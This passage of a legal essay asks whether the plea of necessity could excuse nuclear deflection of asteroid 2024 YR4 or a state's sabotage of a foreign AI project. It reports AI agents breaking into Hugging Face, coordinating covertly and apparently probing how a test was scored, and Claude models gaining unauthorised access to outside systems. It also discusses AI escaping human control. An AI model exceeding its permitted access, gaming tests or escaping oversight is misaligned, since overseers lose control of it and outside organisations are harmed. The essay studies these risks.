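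Many scientists want to keep the nuclear option, as James Green explains in *Planetary Defense*. He cites a 2007 NASA study that rated nearby nuclear explosions 10 to 100 times more effective than the alternatives. Nuclear explosions may be the only workable method for an asteroid more than about 500 metres across, or for one that astronomers discover late, since other methods could need ten years or more. Some scientists disagree because they fear that an explosion would shower the Earth with fragments. In *Enabling planetary defense*, Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin think that fast metal penetrators, which Lubin has helped to develop, may soon deal with smaller asteroids at short notice, but they would still keep nuclear devices for the largest ones.

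### Which treaties it would breach

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the main obstacle to deflecting an asteroid with a nuclear explosion. Its parties may not carry out a nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion" in outer space, so the ban covers peaceful explosions too. The United States, Russia, Britain and India are parties, while China, France and North Korea are not. Byers and Boley argue that the ban has also become customary law, partly because no state has exploded a nuclear device in space since 1963. They admit that states may have refrained only because they learned that such explosions are dangerous. An American test in 1962 disabled six satellites and shut down power grids in Hawaii.

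Kendal and colleagues suggest that the treaty might not cover an explosion far from the Earth, because its purpose was to keep radioactivity out of the human environment. This reading is hard to reconcile with the text, which mentions outer space without any limit.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from putting nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth, installing them on celestial bodies or stationing them in space. The legal group treats any nuclear explosive as a weapon, whatever its owner intends. But Koplow (*Exoatmospheric Plowshares*, 2019) and Green conclude that a state could launch a device straight at an asteroid and explode it promptly without breaching this treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would also bar nuclear powers from giving devices to other states for a mission.

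### Withdrawal, consent and the Security Council

Much earlier legal writing relied on self-defence. Green rejects this because an asteroid is neither armed nor attacking. For the same reason, exploding a device beside one is not force against a state, so the prohibition of force does not bar the plea of necessity here. Some lawyers have suggested that the nuclear treaties' bans are themselves peremptory, but Green finds too few states accept this.

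A state could withdraw from the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which requires three months' notice and "extraordinary events" that jeopardise the state's supreme interests, or from the Outer Space Treaty, which requires a year's notice. No state has withdrawn from either. Green and Koplow both accept that withdrawal would be legal but dislike it, because it would damage treaties that restrain nuclear weapons.

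Consent would protect the acting state only against claims by the states that gave it. The legal group says that states that request, join or support a mission give up their right to complain, but states that object or stay silent do not. Koplow points out that parties to the Limited Test Ban Treaty have also promised not to encourage the nuclear explosions it bans, so their consent might itself breach the treaty. They could all agree to suspend it, but Green counts 125 parties, and one refusal would prevent this.

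Koplow prefers the Security Council, whose binding decisions override other treaties, and has drafted a resolution that it could adopt now. Byers and Boley agree that the Council has the power, and note that it used its binding powers after the 2010 Haiti earthquake. Green is less sure, because he thinks the Council has mostly avoided treating natural disasters as threats to the peace, and he expects a veto if one permanent member suspects that the asteroid is a pretext. Koplow sees an advantage in the veto, because any decision would have the agreement of the most powerful states.

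### How far the plea would reach

The legal group thought necessity might excuse a nuclear explosion if the threat was "clearly and objectively established" and the mission met the other conditions of Article 25. Green likes how strict these conditions are. They would allow an explosion as a last resort against a verified asteroid, but not test explosions or devices kept in space in case an asteroid appeared.

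Byers and Boley apply the "only way" condition to a 2017 exercise in which several states used a nuclear device against an imaginary asteroid. The states had no Security Council authorisation and had not tried ramming the asteroid first. The explosion worked, but Byers and Boley think it would almost certainly have been illegal.

The right to withdraw makes the plea harder to use than these writers suggest. If the impact is a year away, a threatened state can withdraw from the Limited Test Ban Treaty on three months' notice, then launch directly from the Earth without breaching either treaty. Because it has a lawful alternative, its plea should fail. The plea would matter mainly when less than three months remain, or when the acting state is not itself in danger, since Koplow reads the withdrawal clause as protecting only a state's own supreme interests. It would matter more if Byers and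 Boley are right about customary law, because leaving a treaty does not release a state from custom.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4: the published odds

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 at the end of December 2024 and soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The European Space Agency's *Newsletter February 2025* (2025) put its diameter at 40 to 90 metres. An asteroid of 50 to 70 metres probably caused the explosion that flattened more than 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest in 1908, so 2024 YR4 could have destroyed a city but would not have threatened humanity.

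| Date in 2025 | Published odds of impact |
|---|---|
| Early February | About 1.5% |
| 18 February | 2.8% (ESA), 3.1% (NASA) |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.005% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the peak was the highest figure NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger. The figures for 20 and 23 February come from Sky at Night Magazine (2025), and the last figure comes from IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), which ended the alert.

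The estimated chance of a hit rose because astronomers were learning more about the asteroid's path, not because the asteroid was getting more dangerous. As ESA (2025) explained at the peak, astronomers first know only a wide region through which the asteroid will pass, and each observation shrinks it. Suppose the region is 100 times as wide as the Earth and every position in it is equally likely. The chance of a hit is then about 1 per cent. If new observations halve the region and the Earth is still inside it, the chance is about 2 per cent. It keeps rising until either the Earth falls outside the region, as it did here, or a collision becomes nearly certain.

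SMPAG coordinates a response to asteroids more than 50 metres across that have a greater than 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth within 50 years. The odds had passed 1 per cent by early February, but the asteroid might have been smaller than 50 metres. ESA (2025) reported on 3 February that the group had decided to keep monitoring it for the time being.

### Whether the peril was ever grave and imminent

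The peril was grave, since an impact on a populated area could have killed a great many people. But the ICJ treats a distant peril as imminent only if it is "certain and inevitable", and this one never met that test in 2025. Even when an impact seemed most likely, the asteroid had a 97 per cent chance of missing.

The ILC's standard of clear evidence is more favourable to the acting state. Astronomers had clearly established a 3 per cent chance of impact, and a government with a large city on the possible path could argue that nobody would let children into a school with a 3 per cent chance of collapsing. Koplow reads the ILC as treating even a distant peril as imminent on discovery if preventing it takes a long time. This would suit asteroids, but it goes beyond the Court's words, which make imminence depend on certainty, not on the time needed to act.

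On either reading, the plea would have failed because there were alternatives. Nearly eight years remained, and better observations were days away. Heise's *Impact risk just over 3 percent* reported that the German space company OHB was already planning a mission that could nudge the asteroid with a probe when it passed the Earth in 2028. No rule forbids a state from ramming an asteroid, so such a mission would not have needed the plea, although the state would have had to consult others. People could also have left the danger area, since astronomers knew which day the asteroid might hit.

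Suppose a nuclear power had announced on 18 February that it would deflect the asteroid with a nuclear device. If it had given notice of withdrawal from the Limited Test Ban Treaty that day, the withdrawal would have taken effect on 18 May, almost three months after the danger had disappeared. If it had had a rocket ready and exploded the device at once, it would have breached the treaty to avert a collision that was not going to happen. Although nobody knew this on 18 February, its plea would have failed even without hindsight, because it could have found out within a week and would have lost nothing by waiting.

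The other parties could have demanded an apology, a promise not to do it again, and compensation for any damaged satellites. The lasting harm would probably have been to the treaty, since other nuclear powers could have cited the case as a precedent for exploding nuclear devices in space over a 3 per cent chance of impact.

The decision would have been much harder if the odds had stayed at 3 per cent until the asteroid passed out of sight in 2025. The next chance to observe it, in 2028, would also have been the best chance to deflect it. A state that waited for certainty might have acted too late, as Hungary feared it would if it waited to protect its groundwater. But building a rocket breaches no treaty, and nuclear powers already have the explosives. A state could have prepared a mission from 2025 and put off the breach until the 2028 observations showed whether it was necessary. In the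 2019 exercise, participants expected to need more than a year just to build the spacecraft, so a state that prepared nothing might have had no choice in 2028 except a nuclear device.

Such a state might also lose the plea through its own neglect. Koplow raises this possibility for the plea of distress, where a state that failed to pursue non-nuclear methods early enough might have helped cause its own emergency. Under Article 25 the contribution would have to be substantial. Although the state would not have caused the asteroid threat, its failure to prepare may have left a nuclear explosion as the only method that would work.

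### Acting for others, and moving the danger

Most states could not deflect an asteroid themselves. The ILC's 1980 draft let a state plead necessity only to protect its own interests, so the United States could not have used the plea to save a city in India. The 2001 text added the interests of the international community, which a state may invoke the plea to protect and must not seriously impair.

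The change matters least for the largest asteroids. One more than a kilometre across would harm every country, so any state that stopped it would be protecting itself. Byers and Boley estimate that an asteroid of this size strikes about every 500,000 years. Asteroids of 140 metres or more, which can devastate a region, strike about every 30,000 years, and the states with rockets may not be the ones in danger. Heathcote does not accept that the part of Article 25 covering action for others is existing custom, so a state acting purely for others would have the least settled legal basis.

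The legal group concluded that states have no general duty to help one another against an asteroid. Byers and Boley disagree, arguing from the duty to rescue in many national laws and in treaties on the sea, aviation and astronauts. If they are right, it would be odd to require a state to help and then hold it responsible for using the only method that works. But a state's claim to be acting for humanity is harder to check than a claim to be defending its own coast. Koplow notes that in the 1990s China opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests, arguing that it might need nuclear explosions to divert asteroids.

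A deflection can also endanger people who were safe before. An asteroid's possible impact points lie along a narrow strip across the globe, known as the risk corridor. A push moves the impact point along this strip and, if it is strong enough, off the Earth. If the push is too weak, the asteroid lands in another country. According to Kendal and colleagues, the corridor for 2024 YR4 at first included India, and the legal group called shifting the risk from one region to another "extremely problematic".

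A plea of necessity requires that the act not seriously impair another state's essential interest. The legal group said that the acting state must ensure that the asteroid does not hit anyone else. Byers and Boley think that no mission could guarantee this, and would instead require the state to do everything practicable, including measuring the orbit and choosing the least risky method. Their standard is more workable. If an asteroid was certain to hit one city and a mission had a 95 per cent chance of making it miss the Earth, the legal group's version would rule out the plea because of the 5 per cent chance that the asteroid would still hit somewhere. But on any reading of the condition, the plea should fail if a state knowingly steered the asteroid onto a neighbour to save itself.

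The rules on compensation are stricter here than under Article 27. The Liability Convention of 1972 makes a launching state pay for damage that its space objects cause on the Earth, even if it was not at fault. An asteroid is not a space object, so lawyers could argue about whether the spacecraft caused the damage, but the legal group thought that pushing an asteroid onto a country would ordinarily be enough to establish causation. Kendal and colleagues worry that this discourages rescue, because a state that does not act owes no compensation.

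### Why the lawyers prefer an agreed procedure

None of these writers wants to rely on the plea. Leiden Law Blog's *Impact of an asteroid on Earth* reports the legal group's concern that states would interpret "grave and imminent" differently, and that regular use of such defences could weaken international law. Green objects that necessity leaves the decision to the state that wants to act. He proposes a narrow exception to the Limited Test Ban Treaty for launches from Earth against a verified asteroid. Qualified majorities of both independent experts and states would have to approve each launch.

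Any such body may be too slow. In the 2019 exercise, which Byers and Boley recount, an imaginary asteroid was heading for Denver, and participants could not agree to send a nuclear device even as a backup. Their spacecraft rammed the asteroid and saved Denver, but a 60-metre piece broke off and hit New York. Green answers that states could agree on the criteria now, when there is no deadline, and would only have to apply them in an emergency. Koplow's draft resolution has the same aim. States would still have to agree to these rules, and they could still plead necessity if the procedure failed in an emergency.

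### No host state, and unusually good numbers

An asteroid has no host state. Nobody owns it or benefits from it, and deflecting it would not infringe anyone's sovereignty. The acting state would breach its treaty obligations to other states, but most of them would lose nothing, whereas action against a foreign project would deprive the host state of a dam or a laboratory.

In asteroid deflection, the closest thing to a dangerous foreign project is the deflection mission itself. Byers and Boley ask whether a state could attack the rocket before launch if it expected a botched mission to move the impact onto its territory. They discuss this as pre-emptive self-defence and think it unlikely to happen. If the launching state meant no harm, the attacking state's argument would be closer to necessity, but the prohibition of force would be a serious obstacle.

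The evidence about asteroids is also far better than for other dangers. NASA, ESA and a third centre in Italy each calculated the odds that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, and Scientific American reported while the odds were still rising that all three broadly agreed. Astronomers anywhere could add observations and check the result. No comparable method exists for a dangerous technology, and experts may disagree by large factors about the probability of disaster, as they do about AI. Even with agreed numbers, the plea would have failed at every point in the case of 2024 YR4.

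## A dangerous AI project abroad: the test applied

An AI project, unlike an asteroid, has an owner and a host state. Several space agencies can calculate an asteroid's path, but experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI projects are. Some writers nevertheless expect governments to sabotage foreign AI projects, or want governments to be ready to. They justify this as self-defence. None seems to have relied on the plea of necessity, although it fits one of the dangers they fear better than self-defence does.

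### The proposals

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predict that any great power would act to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities at nearly every mental task. They expect rivals to threaten sabotage, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Spies would first find out what a project was doing. Insiders could then tamper with it, or hackers could covertly spoil the training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. In the most extreme case, states could attack data centres, the buildings that house the computers.

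These writers fear both that a rival will use superintelligence to dominate everyone else and that it will lose control of what it builds. Hendrycks and Khoja say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the risk of losing control is greatest when AI systems do AI research on their own and design their successors. A loss of control would endanger even the allies of the state responsible.

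In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect humans to lose control of superintelligence, whoever builds it. They want a worldwide ban, and a draft treaty accompanies the book. Article XII would let a party take "Protective Actions" against any country, including one outside the treaty, on credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence or was about to. These could include cyber operations, seizing chips and military attacks on hardware. Except in an emergency, they could come only after other steps, such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The acting state would have to publish its purpose and stop once the danger had passed.

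These safeguards resemble the conditions of Article 25, but the draft does not rely on necessity. A version with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". It offers as precedents the Security Council's enforcement powers and the international efforts to stop the nuclear programmes of Iran and Iraq. The Council's powers are not a precedent for states acting without it. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, adds the American strike on Iran in June 2025. But Iran had already fired missiles at Israel, while an AI developer will not normally have attacked anyone.

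The treaty could still make the plea unnecessary in some cases. States that joined would have agreed in advance to measures short of force, much as the parties to the 1969 convention agreed to intervention against oil pollution. But the treaty could not bind a state that stayed out, and a clause permitting attacks would be void if it conflicted with a peremptory norm.

### Why self-defence fits a loss of control badly

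Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, consider whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI research. They conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as a use of force or an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not respond in self-defence. They were writing about a race for military and economic advantage, and self-defence fits an accidental loss of control even less well, because the developer wants to keep control of its system as much as everyone else does.

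Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics who call sabotage "unilateral and coercive" that the criticism "mistakes self-defense for aggression". In their view, the coercive act is the attempt to gain total dominance. That reply depends on the rival's purpose, so it does not apply to a company that hopes to sell better software and accidentally loses control of it.

Buchan (2026) makes the best objection to this reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*. Most commentators think a state breaks the prohibition of force only if it meant to use force. They often cite the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, in which the pilots used an outdated map. China protested but did not specifically invoke Article 2(4). But Buchan notes that China condemned the attack "[w]hether deliberate or not", and argues that a state is responsible for the violent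 effects it causes, whatever it intended. One of his examples is a military AI system built to defend a state's own networks that malfunctions and attacks computers abroad.

If Buchan is right, the absence of intent does not by itself rule out self-defence. But he is discussing systems that a state deploys, and most leading AI projects belong to companies, whose acts are not normally attributed to the host state. An armed attack must also be graver than a mere use of force. A state that wanted to act before any harm occurred would also have to show that the harm was coming. Australia and New Zealand, whose statements Buchan cites, count the effects that a state intended or could reasonably expect from a cyber operation. A disaster that most experts think will probably not happen would be hard to describe as reasonably expected.

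The plea of necessity avoids these difficulties, because the danger does not have to come from an attack or from a state. Lahmann has applied it to cyber attacks, as have Arimatsu and Schmitt, and this seems to be about as close as legal writers have come to applying it to AI projects.

### An invented project, with numbers

In this invented case, a private company in the host state plans to let its AI systems design and train their successors with almost no human checking. The host state has licensed the run, which will start in thirty days. Independent experts' estimates of the chance that the company will lose control and a billion people will die range from 1 to 20 per cent. A company in a third country is about six months behind with a similar plan. The acting state subsidises its own leading AI companies, which have raced the host state's company for years.

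One way to decide whether to interfere is to multiply the chance of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. The expected toll of the run is 10 million deaths if the chance is 1 per cent, and 200 million if it is 20 per cent. A cyber operation that stopped the run might cost the company a lot of money but kill nobody. By this method, interfering seems the better choice even on the most sceptical expert's estimate.

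The company in the third country weakens this argument. If the acting state stops the first run, the same danger returns six months later. Say there is a one-in-ten chance that governments will use those months to agree on rules that remove the danger. The operation then saves between 1 million and 20 million lives in expectation. That still favours a cyber operation that kills nobody.

Bombing the data centre is different because it might start a war. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a war that kills a billion people, the expected death toll from the strike is 10 million. If the delay has a one-in-ten chance of helping, the strike saves more lives than it takes, in expectation, only if the run has more than a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster. Some of the experts put the chance above that and others below, so the case for bombing depends on which experts the government believes.

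Real estimates of the danger are no firmer. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They also cite estimates of 10 per cent or more for human extinction, but say that most experts who warn of the threat do not claim it is highly probable. *Superintelligence Strategy* contrasts a "double-digit" tolerance for risk in AI with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance of the first atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere.

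### Whether the acting state could establish the peril

The acting state would easily satisfy the first condition of Article 25, since the survival of its people is an essential interest. The first difficulty would be meeting the peril requirement.

The run is thirty days away, but the deaths might come much later. Some critics of Hendrycks and his colleagues think AI systems could improve themselves to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put this at months to years. If the harm would follow within weeks, the peril is close, and the acting state does not have to prove that disaster is certain. If it would follow in two years, the ICJ's test for distant perils applies, and a 20 per cent chance falls far short of "certain and inevitable". The acting state would then have to argue, as Koplow does about asteroids, that a peril is imminent once the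 last chance to prevent it is close, an argument no court has accepted.

All the experts put the risk at 1 per cent or more, so the acting state could also argue that a 1 per cent chance of a billion deaths is established. This argument has some force, because the word "peril" implies risk. But the odds for asteroid 2024 YR4 came from measurements that anyone could check, whereas the experts' figures are personal judgements. Experts can agree on at least 1 per cent for different reasons, some of them wrong. Most published estimates also concern AI in general, often over a century, while the acting state would have to show that this particular run was dangerous.

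Outsiders with more access than a foreign government is likely to get have recently tried to make that kind of judgement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes work at METR, an American non-profit that evaluates how dangerous AI systems are. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they examined the developer Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' wishes. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. The researchers' best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

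In a dispute, the acting state would cite this review's criticism of the evidence, and the host state would cite its conclusion that the risk was low. The host state would win on this point because the acting state has to prove its plea. But under the precautionary principle, the same gaps in the evidence would count against the developer.

METR had much better access than a foreign government would have when it wrote two reports in November 2026, but the evidence was still ambiguous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but that it was plausible those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, much of the non-public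 evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. A foreign government would have the same problem with less evidence. It would have obtained some of that evidence by spying and might not want to show it to a court.

A developer's own warning thresholds could help the acting state more than outside estimates. If the company in the example had written that continuing past a certain point would be unsafe, and its tests showed that it had passed that point, the acting state could rely on the company's documents. The ICJ used Hungary's documents similarly, though it used them against Hungary, which was the state pleading necessity.

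An accident would be stronger evidence, and small ones have already happened. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reported that about 700 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored.

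Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet.

No state intended any of this, so self-defence would have been a poor fit even if the targets had been abroad. The incidents are good evidence that AI systems can attack outsiders without anyone deciding they should, but much weaker evidence of a danger to a billion people. In the example, a government could use them to show that an accident is possible, but it would need further evidence to show that the coming run was likely to cause a catastrophic one.

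### Other ways to avert it

The acting state would also have to show that it had no other way to stop the run, and thirty days is enough time to try several alternatives. It could ask the host state to delay the start, offer to send experts, or approach the company directly. If the host state and the company are willing to wait for an independent safety test, the plea fails.

The United States and China plan to open a channel for this purpose. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on what President Trump calls "super intelligence", meaning AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the talks were to take place by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and that the two countries would set up a communication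 channel for incidents.

If China were the host state and the United States the acting state, the United States would have to use that channel before claiming that a breach was the only way, but it would not have to wait for the channel to succeed. Neither the talks nor the channel gives anyone power to stop a training run, and an alternative that offers no adequate protection should not defeat the plea. If the host state answered on the third day that it would go ahead whatever the evidence, the acting state's case would then be much stronger than on the first day.

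The Security Council could declare the run a threat to the peace and order a halt, as its response to Ebola suggests. But the United States and China, two likely host states, can both veto its resolutions. If the host state were a permanent member, the acting state would probably only have to show that it had tried the Council or that a veto was certain. Jon Truby, a lawyer at the National University of Singapore, wants the UN to prepare earlier. The Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* describes his proposed framework, which has agreed warning signs, shutdown measures and one authorised channel for communication. If states adopted it, the acting state would have one more lawful step to take before it intervened.

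The "only way" condition also requires that the breach avert the peril. In the example, stopping the run leaves the company in the third country free to try the same thing six months later. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that a small lead could grow quickly once one group automates AI research. But if the acting state stops the leader, the company behind it takes the lead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points to a similar weakness when countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage, since one of them could still build an AI system that escapes control.

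The acting state could answer that delaying a disaster by six months protects people for six months, and that Article 25 does not require a permanent cure. That seems right for the danger from this particular run. The argument would be more convincing if the state could explain how it would use the time, for example to negotiate a ban that also covered the third country.

### The acting state's own programme

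The acting state in the example subsidises the companies racing the host state's company. This subsidy threatens the acting state's plea under several of the conditions.

The host state would argue first that the acting state helped to create the danger. The acting state's companies may have published the methods that the host state's company uses, and competition from them may explain the hurried schedule. Whether this defeats the plea depends on the questions the tribunals in Argentina's cases left unsettled. If contribution means only causation, the acting state's share is probably substantial. If it requires fault, the host state would have to show that promoting a race was at least careless, which would not be difficult if the acting state's own advisers had been warning about the race.

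A state that runs similar projects also has an obvious lawful alternative, which is to offer to stop them if the host state stops this one. If it were willing to sabotage the foreign project but not to pause its own, it would find it hard to argue that sabotage was its only option.

The acting state's own conduct may also cast doubt on the peril. If it believes that this kind of run has a 20 per cent chance of killing a billion people, a court would ask why its own companies are preparing one. The state could answer that its companies check each step more carefully, but it would then have to show that the checks work. METR's reports on Anthropic suggest that this is hard to show even to well-informed outsiders.

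A country with no AI industry would have none of these problems, but it probably could not disrupt a leading developer either. It could ask a more capable state for help. Lahmann thinks only a state that is itself in danger should be able to plead necessity, so the helper's legal position would be uncertain in most emergencies, but in this case the helper is in danger too.

The acting state would also have to show that it was not seriously harming an essential interest of the host state. The host government may see the project as the basis of its future economy or its defence. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* describes a government that believes AI offers a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and says that such a government would be badly wrong about the odds. If the government were right, a court would have to weigh a large and likely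 benefit to one country against a small risk of killing everyone. The risk should usually outweigh the benefit, because the host state's own people are among those who might die and the other countries never agreed to the risk. A short pause would harm the host state far less than destroying the project, so this condition would favour the mildest measure that works.

### Four measures

| Measure | Obligation it would probably break | Does Article 26 bar the plea? | Main weakness of the plea |
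|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a trade or technology treaty | The treaty, unless a security clause covers the measure | No | It would not stop the run |
| Disrupting the run by cyber means | The host state's sovereignty | No, unless the operation amounts to force | Unproven peril and untried alternatives |
| Stopping a chip shipment at sea | The flag state's authority over its ship | Only if stopping the ship amounts to force | The run does not need these chips |
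| Bombing the data centre | The prohibition of force | Yes, on the majority view | No court is likely to reach the conditions |

If the acting state suspends a treaty under which it supplies chips or software to the host state, it uses no force and sends nobody abroad. It may not need an excuse if a security clause in the treaty covers the measure, and a state that could lawfully withdraw from the treaty within thirty days would have an alternative to suspending it. But the company already has the chips for this run, so suspension would not avert the peril. It would mainly put pressure on the host state, which is the purpose of a countermeasure.

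A cyber operation could stop the run itself, so it comes closest to satisfying Article 25. Corn and Jensen think such an operation would usually fall short of force and might break no rule, in which case the acting state would need no plea. Many governments, including Slovenia's, would disagree.

The acting state would have to choose its method carefully. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes hackers who quietly degrade a training run so that the finished system performs badly. That would be a poor choice here, because a company unaware of the damage may release the model anyway, and a damaged model could be harder to control than a sound one. Halting the run openly and explaining why would avert the danger more reliably and let the host state respond. But the company would probably have saved copies of its work and could resume within days. The acting state would then have to repeat the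 operation and show each time that the peril continued and that talks had failed.

In this example, the plea would probably fail even for this measure, because the peril is disputed, the acting state has not offered to pause its own projects, and it helped set the pace of development. The plea could succeed on other facts. If an earlier version of the system had already escaped and damaged networks in several countries, and the host state refused to delay the next run, a government with no such project of its own could make a respectable case for halting that run.

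Chips for the company's next run might cross the high seas on a ship registered in a third country. The nearest precedents for seizing them there are the British bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* and Canada's seizure of the *Estai*. The law of the sea normally lets warships board foreign vessels on the high seas only for listed reasons, such as suspected piracy or slave trading. The acting state could ask the flag state for permission, and would have time to do so because the run would not have started. If the flag state refused, seizing the chips would still be a mild measure, since the acting state could store them, return them later and pay the owner for the delay.

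Lawyers disagree on when stopping a merchant ship counts as force against its flag state. An unarmed, unresisted boarding probably would not, but warships threatening to fire would come much closer, and Article 2(4) also bans threats of force. Stopping every ship that carried chips to the host state could amount to a blockade of its ports, which Resolution 3314 lists as an act of aggression. Article 26 would then bar the plea even on the narrower view of the peremptory norm.

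Bombing the data centre is a use of force against the host state's territory, and on the majority view Article 26 makes it impossible to excuse. The 1 per cent and 20 per cent estimates therefore make no difference, and neither would a 90 per cent estimate. A government could rely on the narrower view and argue that the strike was too small to be aggression. That argument would be difficult to make if the building was worth billions of dollars, was staffed at all hours and also ran services for hospitals and banks. The strike might also fail if the company kept copies of the model elsewhere.

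*Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) discusses Iran's wartime strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 and argues that a commercial data centre supporting military AI may in some circumstances be a lawful target. That rule covers what the parties to an armed conflict may attack, so it gives a state at peace no right to start one.

### The claimed duty to regulate AI

Corn and Jensen doubt that the United States could take countermeasures against China's AI research, because in most cases the research breaks no obligation owed to the United States. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that states do have an obligation to regulate AI, which they derive from the precautionary principle and the right to life. They consider the precautionary principle a general principle of international law, binding even on states that have signed no treaty about AI. They read the right to life as requiring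 states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. Because human extinction would be irreversible, they conclude that states must regulate AI now, even though nobody knows how likely extinction is.

If international law requires states to regulate dangerous AI projects, a host state that left them unregulated would be in breach, and countermeasures would become available. The acting state would then have to prove a breach, which is much easier than proving a peril. Anyone can check whether a country's laws require safety tests, whereas the danger of an unfinished AI system is hidden inside a company. The acting state would also not have to show that its response was the only way to avert the peril.

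After offering to negotiate, or sooner if it had to act urgently to preserve its rights, it could suspend the technology treaty or disrupt the run, provided this was proportionate. It still could not bomb anything, and it could not use a countermeasure to stop a ship from a third country that had done nothing wrong. The plea of necessity would remain its only defence for stopping the ship.

The host state might plead force majeure, arguing that its AI developers had escaped its control. As Albader (2023) explains, that defence is unavailable to a state that caused the situation or assumed the risk of it. A government that had licensed the run would have done at least one of these.

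The argument for the duty has weak points. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden concede that lawyers still debate the contents of the precautionary principle, and international courts have been slow to apply it. In their survey of existing rules, they also find that national laws and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI deal with issues such as discrimination and privacy but do not specifically address the risk of extinction. They present this as a gap that the duty should fill, but it may also mean that governments do not think they have such a duty. They presumably rely on a general principle because it does not depend on state practice in the way custom does.

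Even if the duty exists, the host state in the example may have fulfilled it. By licensing the run it has regulated it in some way, and a duty to regulate does not require the state to forbid the run. The acting state would have to show that the licensing was too poor to fulfil the duty. It might also not be entitled to respond to a breach. The duty rests mainly on people's right to life, and the 2001 Articles leave open whether a state that is not itself injured may take countermeasures over a breach of an obligation owed to everyone. A state whose own population might die could claim to be injured, but nobody would have been hurt yet.

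The duty would also bind the acting state. If its own companies worked without effective rules, the host state could take countermeasures against it. A general duty to regulate would therefore give each major AI power a reason to regulate its own industry before complaining about another's.

### Whether the test is too strict for a danger to everyone

A supporter of sabotage could accept everything above and conclude that the law is wrong. Article 25 requires the acting state to prove the danger, but nobody can completely prove that a system can escape human control and kill a billion people until it does so. Hungary faced a milder version of this problem, but it controlled the dam at Dunakiliti, so it could have let more water into the old riverbed if the damage it feared had begun to appear. There may be no equivalent remedy for an AI system that has copied itself across the internet.

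One way to meet this objection would be to require less proof when more is at stake. Germany's statement on cyber operations contains the beginnings of such a scale, though it concerns how grave a peril must be, not how likely. Without a limit, a government could use this approach to justify interfering with nearly any laboratory, since even a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000. The scale would need a minimum probability, and independent experts to decide whether a project's risk exceeded it, because otherwise each state would rely on its own estimate.

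Leaving the estimates to each state is especially risky with AI because either state could make the plea. In the example, the host state could point to the acting state's companies, cite the same experts and disrupt the companies' training runs. Hendrycks and Khoja report critics' related worry that states might attack too early because of poor intelligence about a rival's progress. They reply that the race creates this danger and that clear warnings, inspections and agreed limits would reduce it. That is a good argument for inspections and limits, but it does not show that a state should be able to excuse an attack when there are none.

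Hendrycks and Khoja also expect international norms to become more accepting of sabotage as governments understand superintelligence better. This could happen, but so far no government seems to have claimed a right to sabotage a foreign AI project because it might escape control. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines the pressures that could lead states to attack a rival's project, but acting under such pressure does not by itself give a state a legal excuse.

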